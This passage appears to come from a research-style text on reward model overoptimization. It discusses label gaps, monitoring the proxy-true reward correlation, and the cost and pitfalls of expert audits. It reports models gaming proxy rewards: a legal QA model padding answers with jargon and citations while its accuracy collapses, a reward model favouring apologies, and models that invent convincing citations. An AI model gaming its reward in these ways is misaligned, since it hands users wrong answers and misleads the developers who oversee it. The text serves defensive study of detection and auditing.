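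That is optimistic because the formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds become too short. The formula also implies that relabeling doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which they attribute to α.

Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment supports the direction of the prediction, though new labels didn't reliably fix a chatbot that had already passed its turning point.

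*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes continually updating the reward model using the chatbot's internal activations. In its example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The activations for eight overoptimized answers looked clearly different from those for eight normal ones. Activations may therefore help identify outputs that exploit a fixed pattern, but they can't show whether the raters themselves were wrong to like an answer.

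All of this evidence concerns the model gap. Fresh quick labels still contain the raters' mistakes, as happened with Ziegler and colleagues' copying summarizer. Postponing a turning point caused by the label gap would require collecting at least some considered judgments as new labels.

### Watching the correlation during training

Another approach is to monitor the correlation between the proxy and true rewards during training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. For each output, they also recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. They calculated the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of 128 outputs.

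The proxy reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The model's outputs grew longer until they reached the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the final answer.

The rolling correlation stayed near zero throughout and finished at −0.020. It therefore showed that the proxy had little to do with correctness, and could have shown this early on, but it could not identify a point of divergence because there was no initial agreement to lose. A window of 128 outputs is also small. The correlation would have a standard error of about 0.09 even if all the outputs were independent, and these came from only 16 questions with eight answers each.

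The average true reward would also have been a poor warning sign. Before training, 50% of outputs were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% were wrong, for an average of 0.03. The collapse in accuracy looked like a small dip because a missing answer scored higher than a wrong one. The share of outputs that contained an answer would have revealed the problem immediately.

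Sahoo and Shenk also built a score from the same surface features as the reward, to detect answers that merely look lawyerly. Training raised this score from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, so it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that a monitor must be structurally independent of the proxy. Their results come from a single training run.

A falling rolling correlation would also need careful interpretation, because restriction of range can cause it. And the method requires knowing the truth about every output. Sahoo and Shenk had an answer key for their roughly 15,000 outputs, but monitoring that many with considered judgments, at five hours each, would take about 75,000 hours.

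### The cost of a direct audit

A cheaper check is to collect considered judgments at a few checkpoints. Suppose a developer wants to know whether agreement between quick and considered judgments has fallen from 75% to 65%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, the number of considered labels needed at each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 325

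Two checkpoints need 650 labels. At ten minutes per label, that is about 108 hours of work, which many developers could manage. At five hours per label, it is 3,250 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time expert. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 labels per checkpoint.

The developer can often get a more useful result with less work by having careful judges compare the old and new models' answers to the same prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. If the old model's answers would win 60% of the time, about 195 comparisons give the same chance of detecting the decline. If they would win 55% of the time, it takes about 780. This test measures directly whether quality has fallen, so restriction of range can't distort the result as it can in a test of agreement.

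#### Which outputs to audit

The audit has to use current outputs, because optimization can make a rare flaw common. In the version of Gans's example where 0.2% of the starting model's outputs are bad but get the highest reward, a random sample of 325 outputs from that model has a 52% chance of containing no bad ones. After best-of-1,000 sampling, about 86% of the selected outputs are bad, so a sample of ten would almost certainly contain at least one.

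Auditing the model's current highest-scoring outputs can also give advance warning, because further optimization will make outputs like these more common. A developer could sample 64 answers to each prompt and have experts judge the one with the highest reward. If these top-scoring answers are worse than the model's typical answers, the turning point may be near. The test is imperfect for reinforcement learning, which may find answers unlike any of the 64.

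#### When the audit becomes a target

An audit loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true agreement rate of 75%, and the developer audits each with 325 separate labels. Chance alone will make the highest-scoring one look about 4.5 points better than it is. A fresh set of labels on the chosen checkpoint would remove this error.

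Fresh labels from the same experts won't remove their blind spots. If the experts never check citations, repeatedly choosing the model they prefer can favor one that invents convincing citations, and training on their verdicts would favor such a model more strongly. The considered judgment is then another proxy, though probably a better one than a click. A developer can slow this down by keeping audit labels out of training, using them for only a few decisions, and occasionally bringing in experts who check the work differently.
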